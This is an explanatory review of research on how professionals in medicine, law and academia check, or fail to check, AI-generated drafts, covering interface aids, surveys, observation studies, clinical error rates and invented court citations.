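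Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make users think before they can accept an AI's suggestion. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which such designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, which makes these designs hard to introduce in a busy workplace.

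Ashktorab and colleagues tested three designs on written answers. They asked 34 employees of a large company to answer personnel questions, on subjects such as maternity leave and air travel. Each question came with a reference document, and these averaged about 555 words. An AI drafted each answer using versions of Flan-T5-XXL, a model much older and weaker than those in use at the end of 2026. Each employee completed eight tasks, which makes 272 in total, and half of the drafts contained hallucinations. The employees got one of the three designs, which was switched on for half of their tasks:

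- They wrote their own answer before seeing the draft.
- They read the reference document before seeing the question.
- They saw colours marking which parts of the document resembled the draft.

The employees' answers were better overall with a design than without one. Hallucinated drafts made the answers worse, and the designs did not significantly reduce that harm. With only about 11 people per design, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

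Some employees wrote a correct answer, then saw the AI's hallucinated draft and added its conflicting answer to their own text. In an invented example, an employee correctly writes that a leave of absence can last 26 weeks, then adds the draft's claim that it can last 13. A multiple-choice trial would make them choose one answer, but in a written report they can include both and leave the reader to find the contradiction. Writing their own draft first therefore protects people only if they compare it with the AI's and resolve the differences.

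The evidence that people should decide before seeing the AI's answer is also mixed in medicine. Among physicians who got written explanations in the study by Xu and colleagues, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's suggestion first than when they decided first. But the study divided 153 physicians among eight groups, so that difference is only about four people. The order had no clear effect on final accuracy. Every physician in the CORA trial decided first, and many still gave up correct answers. Deciding first adds the time of an unaided diagnosis, which is little extra if the doctor would have made one anyway.

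### Highlighting possible errors and omissions

A tool can also direct attention to particular passages. Researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested this in a field experiment, which they describe in *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (MIT Sloan Management Review). According to *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024), an article by an Accenture executive, 140 of the firm's research professionals took part. Each had 70 hours to submit two summaries of company profiles and could use as much of a ChatGPT draft as they liked.

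One group saw the draft without highlights. A second group saw possible errors highlighted in orange and, below the draft, a blue list of information from the prompt that the draft had left out. A third group saw all of this, plus purple highlights on text that matched trusted sources.

People without highlights found 17% of the omissions. Those who saw errors and omissions marked found 54%, and those who also saw the purple text found 48%. The group without highlights also missed more errors than either of the other groups, by 31% on the first summary and 10% on the second. MIT Sloan Management Review doesn't report how often people rejected correct statements, so it is unclear whether they became better at recognising errors or just more suspicious.

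Highlighting errors and omissions did not significantly increase working time. Also highlighting probably correct statements, in purple, increased it significantly, by 43% on the first summary and 61% on the second compared with no highlights. Each task normally takes one to two hours without AI. People who saw the purple highlights found no more omissions than those who didn't, so these highlights seem to have slowed the work without improving the check.

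This is the clearest evidence that an aid can help people find omissions, which citations cannot do. But the omitted information was in the prompt, so the tool had a list of what the draft should contain. A tool that summarises a long record has no such list and must first identify the important facts. The highlights may also have been better than a real product's, because people as well as software prepared them.

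The researchers deliberately left some errors unmarked to test whether highlights made people more attentive in general. The published account does not report results for those errors separately. Those results matter because readers may assume that a statement without a highlight is safe, and would then catch more of the marked errors but fewer of the unmarked ones.

Participants in all three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they were now more aware of the types of error to look for. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* (Stackpole), the MIT researcher Renée Gosline interprets this as a sign of overconfidence. Similar ratings alone do not show that, because the question was about awareness, not how many errors people thought they had found. The ratings may only mean that the highlights did not teach people what to look for, in which case people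 would lose the benefit once the highlights were removed.

### Which aids help people reject wrong answers

The best direct evidence of helping people reject or correct wrong output is for links to sources and highlights on possible errors. Both can give the reader a reason to doubt a particular statement. Written explanations mostly made people more likely to accept an answer, because a model's explanations usually support its answer whether or not it is right. Explanations that contained a visible contradiction did help people reject wrong answers, but a better model is likely to produce fewer of these contradictions.

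When none of the cited passages supports an answer, a physician has good reason to doubt it, and CORA's physicians nearly always kept their own right answers in that situation. But citing a passage on the right topic can make a wrong answer more credible. Traffic lights improved scores overall, but the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting wrong advice and how much from accepting right advice. Forced thinking has shown no clear benefit for written answers that contain hallucinations.

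The time an aid takes matters more as errors become rarer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links added about 11 seconds to each question when Theta was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong, and led people to reject one more wrong answer in ten. With half of the answers wrong, the links added about seven minutes for each extra rejection. If only 2% were wrong and people behaved the same way, they would add about 98 minutes, nearly all of it spent on right answers. Highlights avoid most of this added time if they mark few correct statements, but then the reader depends on the tool to mark the errors.

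Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment to help determine when citations do harm. Researchers would randomly pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely share their topic, and would show some answers without a citation. One group would reconsider its answers without AI, so that researchers could measure how much of the improvement comes from a second look.

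## How professionals say they check, and what they are seen to do

In many experiments on AI advice, researchers give participants the evidence they need and ask them to judge every answer. At work, professionals decide whether and when to check an answer, and where to look. Researchers can ask professionals about these decisions or watch them work.

### Confidence and effort in a survey of knowledge workers

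Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Their jobs ranged from software and design to office administration and teaching. Nearly all used ChatGPT, and 72% were under 35. Each described three tasks they had done with AI, and 936 of these examples were usable.

For each task, respondents said whether they had thought critically. The researchers had explained critical thinking beforehand with examples such as checking the accuracy of computer code. Respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output.

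The professionals reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples. Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of thinking critically, which would lower a 60% chance to about 43%. Each extra point of confidence in themselves was associated with about 30% higher odds, and confidence in evaluating the output had a similar association.

These associations do not show that trust in AI makes people careless. Someone may trust an AI with a task because it has done that task well many times, and it is then reasonable to check less. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the AI's answers were right, so they could not tell whether people's confidence was justified.

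The most common reason respondents gave for not thinking critically was trust in the AI (83 people). Fifty-eight found its answers hard to judge, often because they did not know the subject, 55 considered the task trivial, and 44 lacked time. Eleven did not see critical thinking as part of their job, including one who wrote marketing pages and left verification to another part of the team. This works only if those colleagues know that nobody has checked the text yet.

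The researchers also asked whether AI had changed the effort required for six kinds of thinking, on a five-point scale from "much less effort" to "much more effort". For evaluating and quality checking, respondents reported less effort in 55% of examples and more in 16%. For comprehension, which includes organising and summarising information, the figures were 79% and 5%. AI seemed to save effort less often on checking than on understanding the material.

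People who were more confident in the AI also reported putting less effort into evaluating its output, while those more confident in themselves reported putting in more. Both associations were modest. A person who knows a subject well may see more to correct in an answer.

In their comments, 111 respondents said they put less effort into finding information, and 56 said they put more into verifying it. A lawyer wrote that AI tended to invent material that agreed with whatever point he was making, and that checking it by hand took valuable time. Lee and colleagues conclude that effort shifts from producing work to verifying it, adapting it and supervising the AI.

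### How often people say they verify

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked ChatGPT users whether they verified the information it gave them. They surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always did, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. These were general users, about a quarter of them students, so the figures may not hold for doctors or lawyers.

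Even the 38% is probably too high. Some participants who said they always verify also admitted relying uncritically on AI summaries. They may have thought that only factual answers needed verifying, and that a summary was just a shorter version of a text they already had. One participant realised the risk only when the survey showed an example of a hallucination, and then worried about the many texts ChatGPT had already summarised for them.

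A quarter of participants said they checked more carefully when a mistake would matter more. Others waited for a warning sign, including one who wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". A therapist who followed that rule would have missed the wrong date in the invented journal summary.

The wording of the question also affects the result. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. That figure is consistent with only 11% never verifying anything, because someone who checks some answers can still rely on others unchecked.

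Medical professionals report more checking. Kim and colleagues surveyed 75 people in late 2024 for their work on medical hallucinations. Only 23 were physicians, and most of the others were medical researchers or data analysts. Fifty-one respondents, 85% of those who answered the question, said they cross-referenced external sources, and 12 said they consulted colleagues or experts.

However, respondents were asked how they dealt with hallucinations, so their answers show what people do once they suspect an error, but not how often they check an answer that looks fine. Respondents mentioned hallucinations in literature reviews 38 times and in summaries of electronic health records only four times. They may rarely have used AI to summarize records, or they may have missed the errors in the summaries.

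### What general practice trainees describe

Interviews give a better idea of what people mean by checking. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 doctors training as general practitioners in the German state of Baden-Württemberg between March and June 2026. Fifteen used AI daily or several times a week, mostly to get ideas for possible diagnoses or to answer questions about medicines. They described several ways of checking its answers:

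| Way of checking | Trainees who described it | Evidence beyond the AI's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the answer with guidelines or standard reference works | 12 | Yes |
| Judging it by their own medical knowledge | 9 | Yes, but only on matters they already know |
| Checking the sources the AI gives | 6 | Yes, if they read the source |
| Questioning the AI further | 6 | No, unless its reply leads them to a source |

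Fourteen of the 17 trainees interviewed described at least one check against a guideline, a reference work or a cited source. This shows that they knew how to check, but not how often they did. They had also volunteered for an interview about AI, while the other 31 trainees the researchers contacted did not take part.

The trainees knew they could miss errors when relying on their own knowledge. One explained that to notice an error, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge". The Chinese trainees who judged GPT-4o's exam answers had only their own knowledge to rely on, and they missed most of the faulty answers.

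Nine of the German trainees also used AI to confirm an assessment they had already made, some because they had no senior colleague at hand. Agreement between doctor and AI is evidence that the assessment is right, but weaker evidence than it may seem. In the Spanish trial of a diagnostic copilot, the doctor's first diagnosis matched the tool's hidden suggestion in 66 consultations, and both were wrong in 19 of them (29%). Those cases were deliberately difficult, so the share would probably be lower in ordinary practice, unless the AI merely repeats a diagnosis that the doctor suggested.

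Nine trainees recognised this danger of false security. Twelve had come across hallucinations themselves, often invented references. Fourteen insisted that the decision remained with the doctor, but three acknowledged that AI had strongly influenced them or nearly done so. Doctors can sincerely say they make every decision even when the main idea came from the AI.

### Watching researchers check answers

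In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 11 doctoral students and five postdoctoral researchers use language models for their own academic work. Most used GPT-4o through ChatGPT. Each spent 30 minutes thinking aloud while doing a task they had already planned, such as finding literature or summarising a paper. The observers did not tell them beforehand that they were interested in verification, to avoid prompting extra checks.

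Participants often began checking when something looked wrong, such as a claim that conflicted with what they knew, a summary that did not sound like the paper's authors, or a bold statement with no reference. One participant became suspicious after noticing that the model had merged two items from a list in the source.

Participants checked selected points in summaries of papers they knew, but they often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking, even though they were less able to recognise errors in them. Only four of the 16 participants did summarising tasks, so this pattern needs confirmation, but it is worrying for professionals who use summaries because they have not read the source.

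Participants also tended to check points central to their research and let minor ones pass. Six noticed an inaccuracy and accepted the answer anyway. One saw that a summary named GPT-4 where the paper had used GPT-4V, a version that can read images, and decided that the difference did not matter. A reader may therefore have noticed an error that remains in the final text.

Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for a paper, thesis or other research. This saves time if they never use much of the material. But a false claim can influence which papers someone reads next, before they write anything, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the checking may never happen.

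A successful check could also lead someone to stop checking. One participant searched for a quotation because earlier ones had been inaccurate, and found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph. The participant then accepted the next two quotations without looking them up. This fits the low-prevalence effect, but it is only one case.

### Which checks worked

Participants checked answers by opening the cited papers, searching for them in Google Scholar, looking up their authors, asking the model for better sources or consulting a second model. Visani Scozzi and colleagues describe individual successes and failures but do not give success rates.

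Even finding one phrase in a paper could be difficult. One participant searched for "mind perception theory" and got no result, then removed "theory" and found the passage. Phrase searches failed for others because the model had paraphrased the source or they could not remember its exact wording. Page numbers made the search much easier, but the tools seldom gave them.

Asking the model for sources sometimes made things worse. One participant asked three times for research on a new topic and received invented references in a convincing academic format, plus the same two links, which were only partly relevant. Newer models rarely invent references. Many of the answers participants received also began by restating the question, which made the rest seem relevant when it was not, and better citations may not fix this. Some participants assumed they had caused the mismatch and reread their prompts.

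Another participant discarded a paper because a research tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review. Errors of this kind are especially hard to study because the discarded paper does not appear in the finished work, so a reviewer who checked every sentence would not find the mistake.

In the most independent check, a participant asked ChatGPT for a worked example of a formula and then recalculated the values with a separate program. Comparing two language models' answers is quicker, but both answers may contain the same mistake.

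Thinking aloud reveals conscious decisions better than habits. The observers missed most quick decisions not to check, because participants did not mention them. The study is therefore good evidence of what prompts participants to check, but it can't show how many claims they accepted without considering whether to check them.

### What people's clicks reveal

Computer logs can record behaviour that people do not mention. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting of 77 people recruited at two universities. Their average age was 22, so most were not experienced professionals.

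Participants worked with a chatbot based on GPT-4, in which the researchers had planted plausible errors. They had 15 minutes to summarise a 700-word science article and another 15 minutes to plan a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot made 11 errors in the first task and 20 in the second. Participants also ranked how useful objects would be for survival on the moon or in a desert. The researchers measured over-reliance by how much the errors affected participants' final answers.

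In the trip-planning task, participants who relied too much on the chatbot typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often taking whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. In the summarising task, low over-reliance was also associated with reading at the start. One participant described having an idea of what to write before adapting the chatbot's text.

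The link between pasting and errors is partly built into the measure, because errors were counted in the final text and anyone who pastes a whole paragraph brings its errors along. The researchers also searched through many possible patterns of behaviour, so the results are more useful for suggesting further research than for identifying careless users. A doctor who pastes a paragraph and then carefully compares it with the record may look careless in a log.

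Doubt alone is not enough to catch an error. In the ranking task, some participants paused for a long time, questioned the chatbot and then accepted its wrong answer. The researchers had instructed it to defend its errors with convincing reasons, which probably made it less likely than an ordinary model to correct them. Still, a trainee who checks an answer by discussing it with the AI can end up accepting an error in the same way.

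### Comparing stated habits with behaviour

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review the evidence on AI tools that organisations provide, such as customer service chatbots and medical assistants. They separate scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong) from verification and from reliance. They also distinguish trying to verify an answer from succeeding. For example, a doctor who doubts a dose may look it up in the wrong table and prescribe it anyway.

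Blanchard and colleagues compare 18 studies, all of which examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. Few of the studies examine organisations' own tools in real use. Blanchard and colleagues also point out that researchers sometimes rely on reported satisfaction or confidence instead of observing behaviour. In one experiment, people enjoyed searching with a language model more than with a conventional search engine, even when their decisions were less accurate.

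People can become more sceptical of AI without changing what they do. One experiment in the review made people more sceptical of AI in general, but particular false claims influenced them just as much. In another, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed 16 researchers, nine of whom said they did not trust language models but used them because they were useful.

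The gap between stated and actual checking is hard to measure. Only 11% of the German-speaking users reported never verifying, whereas 61% of the Americans who answered questions with the AI called Theta never opened a source. But these were different people, and the Americans had less reason to check answers in a quiz than they would in their own work. Some people may also have judged the answers from what they already knew and counted this as verification.

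That ambiguity probably explains part of the gap. Ryser and colleagues count the use of domain knowledge as verification, and some of the German trainees counted questioning the AI. People may also report checks that they have postponed but still intend to make. They can easily remember looking something up, but have little reason to remember the many sentences that raised no suspicion.

Researchers could test self-reports directly by asking professionals how often they check, recording their work for a few weeks and comparing the two. Until researchers do this, a statement such as "I always verify" is best treated as evidence of what the speaker considers good practice.

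### How researchers measure perceived effort

Researchers also use surveys to measure how demanding the work feels. The simplest method is to ask one question, as Lee and colleagues did for each kind of thinking. This is quick, so researchers can repeat it for several tasks, but they learn little about why a task felt easy or hard.

The NASA Task Load Index is a workload questionnaire that NASA developed in the 1980s. People rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers usually convert each rating to a 0–100 scale. For performance, 0 means perfect success and 100 means failure. Many researchers average the six ratings. In the original version, people also compare the six factors in pairs to show which contributed most to their workload, and researchers weight the ratings accordingly.

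In an invented example, a doctor rates writing a consultation note at 70, 10, 60, 20, 65 and 45, in the order above, for an average of 45. With an AI draft, her ratings are 30, 10, 30, 10, 25 and 15, and the average falls to 20. Her ratings would be the same if she had overlooked a wrong dose in the draft, because she rates how well she thinks she did.

A rating of the whole task can also hide a shift from writing to checking. Suppose the doctor used to spend 12 minutes writing a note and two minutes checking it. With AI, she spends one minute preparing the draft and six checking it. The total falls from 14 minutes to seven, while the time spent checking triples. She could truthfully report that the task has become easier and that checking has become more work. Researchers would have to ask about drafting and checking separately to learn this.

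Ratings of how reliable an output seems have a similar limitation. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) presents a ten-item questionnaire for such ratings, but researchers have not yet compared its scores with the outputs' actual accuracy.

### An easier task or a skipped check

Lee and colleagues give four reasons why AI might make critical thinking feel easier: people may do as much of it as before but with support, leave some of it to the AI, think less, or mistake an easier task for easier critical thinking. The researchers noticed this last confusion in some answers, often when respondents were satisfied with the AI's output. Satisfied users may have no reason to reflect on whether they checked it.

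To separate an easier check from a skipped one, researchers need to know what people consulted and how many errors they caught. If perceived effort falls, the combinations suggest different explanations:

| Use of the source material | Share of known errors caught | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The task has become easier without weakening the check |
| Less | Lower | People are skipping checks that would have found errors |
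| Unchanged | Lower | People still look at the source but check less effectively |
| Less | Unchanged | People are skipping unnecessary checks or choosing them better |

Researchers would need to know which errors were in the notes before clinicians checked them. If researchers only counted the errors in finished notes, a more accurate model could make clinicians look like better checkers even if they had stopped checking. Researchers would also have to compare errors of similar difficulty and record how often clinicians changed correct statements.

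Studies of note-drafting tools usually lack such data and focus on documentation time and the burden on clinicians. These measures can show that a tool relieves doctors, which is valuable. But time and burden would likely both fall whether a draft is good and needs few corrections or is poor and nobody reads it closely.

Review time is more informative when researchers compare it with the length of the source. If a therapist opens the invented journal for the first time and approves the summary five minutes later, she cannot have read the whole journal, which takes 36 minutes to read, even if she believes she checked carefully. A long review is much weaker evidence of how well someone checked. Without warnings, the clinicians in *CARE* missed about half of the omissions even though their reviews took 11 minutes.

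## Errors that pass review in hospitals and courts

To find out what professionals miss in their own work, researchers have to compare the AI's draft with the signed version. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, October 2026) reports a trial that did this in a paediatric emergency department. Clinicians removed most of the AI's unsupported statements but left most of its wrongly expanded abbreviations.

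### Discharge papers in a children's emergency department

The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to two groups and analysed results for 117. Staff used standard templates to assemble discharge papers for 59 of these children. For the other 58, a language model running on the hospital's own computers wrote drafts, and clinicians reviewed them.

| What clinicians did with the AI drafts | Number |
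|---|---|
| Edited the draft | 48 of 58 (83%) |
| Removed an unsupported addition | 18 of 22 (82%) |
| Corrected a wrong abbreviation expansion | 6 of 22 (27%) |

Clinicians edited five out of six drafts, but 20 of these 44 errors remained. As with the AI-drafted replies to patients, editing a draft did not necessarily mean verifying it. Counting edits also misses verification that changes nothing, as when a doctor compares every line with the record and finds no errors, so it cannot measure how often drafts are verified.

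Although the numbers are small, the gap between the two kinds of error is unlikely to be due to chance. It may be because clinicians who have just treated a child can recognise a symptom that nobody mentioned. They also know what their own abbreviations mean, so they may read the intended meaning into a wrong expansion without noticing the error. Some may have noticed a wrong expansion and considered it harmless.

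The remaining errors did little visible damage. Families in both groups understood the discharge information about equally well, and the researchers rated no discrepancy in the 117 final medical records as seriously consequential. But with only 58 AI-assisted records, the true rate of serious discrepancies could still be as high as 5%, or 1,000 records a year in a department that discharges 20,000 children annually.

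### Whether editing improves a draft

Review can remove a large share of errors. *For the record*, a review of software that turns spoken consultations into notes, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. That research tested speech recognition, not language models, and a misheard word is often easy to spot because the sentence no longer makes sense.

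Editing can also make a draft less complete. In a South Korean study described in JUCM, an American journal of urgent care medicine, six emergency doctors wrote their own discharge notes for 50 cases and also edited AI drafts for them. Raters scored completeness on a five-point scale, giving the doctors' own notes 4.03, the edited drafts 4.23 and the unedited drafts 4.34. The doctors apparently cut some details that the raters wanted to keep. They may have had good reasons, but a hospital that counted every cut as a correction would overestimate what the review achieved.

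AI drafts can save doctors little time once they have to review them. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a 2025 trial at an eye department in Kyoto, 17 doctors wrote documents for simulated patients. Those who edited AI drafts finished each discharge summary about a minute sooner on average, but the data were also compatible with them taking half a minute longer. They took longer on average to finish referrals.

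### Error rates and what they count

How much reviewers have to catch depends on how many errors the drafts contain, and published rates range from about 1% to over 40%. Much of this range comes from differences in what researchers count. Four evaluations show the problem:

- Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied a tool that gave advice on patients at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya between July and September 2024. It ran on GPT-4o.
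- Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors compare AI-written consultation notes with transcripts, sentence by sentence. At least one of the researchers works for Tortus AI, a company that makes such software.
- Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, tested GPT-4 on 100 emergency visits in San Francisco.
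- Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August 2026 preprint on a summarising tool from Epic, a maker of medical record software. Seven hospitals used the tool.

| Evaluation | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Agweyu and colleagues | 3.4% of 1,469 responses | – |
| Asgari and colleagues | 1.47% of 12,999 sentences in the notes | 3.45% of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts |
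| Kornblith | 42% of 100 summaries | 47% of 100 summaries |
| Yesil Science | 11.8% of 40,452 statements, as flagged by software | – |

The rates of 1.47% and 42% could describe drafts of similar quality. Asgari's notes averaged 29 sentences, so if 1.47% of sentences contained a hallucination and errors were independent, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one.

The different denominators also make omissions look less common than they are. In Asgari's study, the omission rate was a little over twice the hallucination rate, but the transcripts were almost four times as long as the notes. Each note had an average of 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations. The reviewers found 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, counting an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Someone who only checked every sentence in the notes against the transcripts could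 therefore miss more than three-quarters of the major errors.

Asgari's rates are averages over 18 versions of the software, each tested on the same 25 consultations. One version was meant to improve the notes by first breaking the transcript into separate facts, but it produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Better instructions reduced major hallucinations from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier estimates that notes written by people contain at least one error and four omissions on average. The AI notes compare well with those estimates, which may be based on different definitions.

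The rate for Epic's tool is less certain because software did the counting. It divided each of 671 summaries into about 60 statements and flagged about seven per summary as unsupported. The researchers had compared the software's judgements with physicians' on only five summaries, and the two differed on 3% of statements. If they differed as often on the rest, the true rate would be between about 9% and 15%. An unsupported statement isn't necessarily entirely invented, although Yesil Science calls the flagged statements fabricated.

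Epic's tool used on average only 5.8% of the notes available for a patient. Many hospital notes repeat earlier ones, so the tool may have lost less information than this suggests. When the tool created a summary a second time, the meaning stayed the same in only 38% of cases. Even so, 46% of the clinicians surveyed felt comfortable relying on the tool's output with little verification.

### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

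The Kenyan evaluation also compared the tool's advice with the clinicians' final notes. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. The clinicians drafted a note, could ask the tool for comments on it, and then decided whether to change it.

Misread abbreviations and drug names accounted for 14 of the 50 hallucinations, the largest identified group. The tool once expanded "FGC", meaning "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". The clinicians in the paediatric trial missed most of the wrong expansions in their drafts, although one this odd should be easy to notice. A hospital could reduce such errors by giving the model a list of local abbreviations or telling it not to expand abbreviations.

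Physicians who reviewed the Kenyan records considered 115 of the tool's responses potentially harmful. The final note fully or partly reflected the harmful advice in 67 of these cases (58%). There were safety concerns about the clinicians' own first notes in 547 cases, and changes prompted by the tool reduced or removed the risk in only 118 of them (22%). Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful than on beneficial advice.

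This conclusion is probably too strong. The researchers audited the 37 responses with major safety concerns and found that many reflected judgement calls. In most, the tool had omitted something or endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's note, rather than recommending something harmful. If the clinician then left the note unchanged, the mistake would look like harmful advice that the clinician had followed, but beneficial advice counted as followed only if the clinician changed the note. Clinicians made no changes in response to the tool in 62% of cases, which by itself would make harmful advice seem more influential than beneficial advice.

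The tool may still have done more good than harm. It reduced risk in 118 cases, while harmful advice appeared in the final note in 67, and follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the advice. But the study had no comparison group without the tool, and it did not compare the severity of the risks removed with that of the risks added.

### Evidence that doctors use drafts with care

A pilot at Stanford had more favourable results. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that 11 hospital doctors received a new AI summary of each patient's stay every night for ten weeks. The tool ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared its drafts with the patient's notes and added citations. Doctors used its text in 57% of 384 discharges, so they did not accept it automatically.

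The doctors rated the safety of 100 unedited summaries. They saw no potential for harm in 88. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They considered one summary likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators decided that it posed no risk. These doctors were treating the patients themselves, so they had much better evidence for checking a summary than somebody meeting the patient for the first time would.

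However, the ratings include only the errors that the doctors noticed. The researchers write that doctors could identify the omissions during review, but an omission that every doctor missed would not have appeared in the feedback. The low hallucination rate has the same limitation, although a newer model and automatic cross-checks are probably part of the reason the rate is low.

Nearly a third of the doctors estimated that the drafts saved them more than 15 minutes per summary, but the measured average was 2.9 minutes and not statistically significant. The doctors' average exhaustion score still fell from 1.75 to 1.20, which suggests that the drafts made the work feel easier without making it much faster. Three of the ten doctors who answered the survey reported a higher mental load.

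*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial of PreA, a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The trial involved 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals, and it found no sign that doctors copied PreA's content wholesale. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each PreA report. That is too short to verify a medical history, but they then gathered their own evidence by examining the patient.

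Specialists also spent less time gathering that evidence. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes with PreA and 4.4 without it. They may have skipped questions that the report had already answered well, or accepted some wrong answers without asking again.

The specialists' diagnoses agreed with PreA's in about two-thirds of cases. In most of the rest, the doctor's note contained no diagnosis, and outright disagreement was rare. The agreement could mean that PreA was usually right or that specialists followed it. The Spanish copilot trial could separate these explanations because its tool also generated suggestions that doctors never saw. PreA did not interview patients in the comparison group, so there is no way to tell from this trial how often their specialists would have agreed with it.

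When a tool is meant to produce text for copying, copying is a poor sign of over-reliance. *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption* (Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch hospital pilot with 379 AI-drafted discharge summaries, in which doctors copied AI text in 58.5% of admissions. A doctor who has checked a good draft should copy it. Copying from PreA's reports would have been more worrying, because they were meant to inform a specialist's own assessment.

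### Invented citations in court filings

Doctors may miss an error because finding it takes too long or requires knowledge they lack, but a lawyer can quickly check whether a court decision exists. In 2023, in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited six decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, instead of looking it up in a legal database, and had received confirmation that it was.

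Any lawyer can look up a citation in a minute or two, and the search will almost certainly show if the decision does not exist. In cases like this, therefore, the lawyer either did not check at all or did not check against independent evidence. These cases provide little evidence about whether lawyers can recognise a subtle error when they look for one.

Suppose a filing cites 20 decisions and each takes two minutes to look up, so checking them all takes 40 minutes. If each citation has a 1% chance of being invented, the filing has an 18% chance of containing at least one invented citation. Checking all 20 is worthwhile if filing an invented citation would do more harm than losing about 220 minutes (40 ÷ 0.18). If a newer model invents only one citation in 1,000, the threshold rises to about 34 hours. A court sanction, a damaged reputation or a lost case could easily do more harm than losing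 that much time.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. Researchers can't calculate an error rate from such records alone, because they would also need to know how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, how many inventions they removed before filing, and how many nobody noticed. More cases in the database could mean that lawyers have become careless, that more people use AI, or that judges and opponents check more citations. Some of the invented citations also come from people representing themselves, not from lawyers.

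The records also over-represent errors that are easy to prove. An opponent can show in minutes that a cited decision does not exist, but may need hours to show that a filing misrepresents a real one. Courts could therefore see fewer invented citations as models improve, while misrepresented decisions go unnoticed.

In a small study of law students who used AI for an assignment, completely invented sources were rare, but false or irrelevant statements attributed to real sources were more common. Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer at the University of Wollongong, reported the results in the Australian legal magazine LSJ. He had taught the students to use AI for an assignment on driverless cars and to verify its output, then analysed the work of the 28 students (out of 72) who agreed to take part.

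One student wrote that driverless cars could remove up to nine out of ten cars in urban areas. The student cited a real source and gave the right number, but the source made this claim only for shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a medium-sized European city.

Alimardani suggests that some students may have gone through "verification drift": they began cautiously but gradually came to believe that checking was unnecessary, because the model sounded confident and was mostly accurate. The study relied on finished assignments and the students' own notes about their use of AI, so it could not track their checking over time. The explanation also may not apply to practising lawyers, who have more to lose than students.

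His experience of marking is more direct evidence of how long such checks take. He initially overlooked several plausible inaccuracies in the assignments and found them only when he spent several hours on each assignment, comparing its claims with the cited sources. He concludes that for some tasks, using AI and then checking everything may take longer than ordinary legal research.

### Who is liable for an unchecked error

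Lawyers have a strong incentive to check their citations, because courts hold the person who signs a filing responsible for it. Liability for medical AI is less settled. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama case over a patient's death in which the developer of a heart-screening tool escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A contract can therefore protect a developer from liability on the grounds that a doctor reviews the tool's output, even if the doctor could not have detected the error.

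In October 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) described a plan by the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American doctors, to divide responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems. In November, the association called for laws to protect doctors when an AI product harms a patient despite being used as intended. A hospital that requires doctors to use a tool would share responsibility for the tool's errors.

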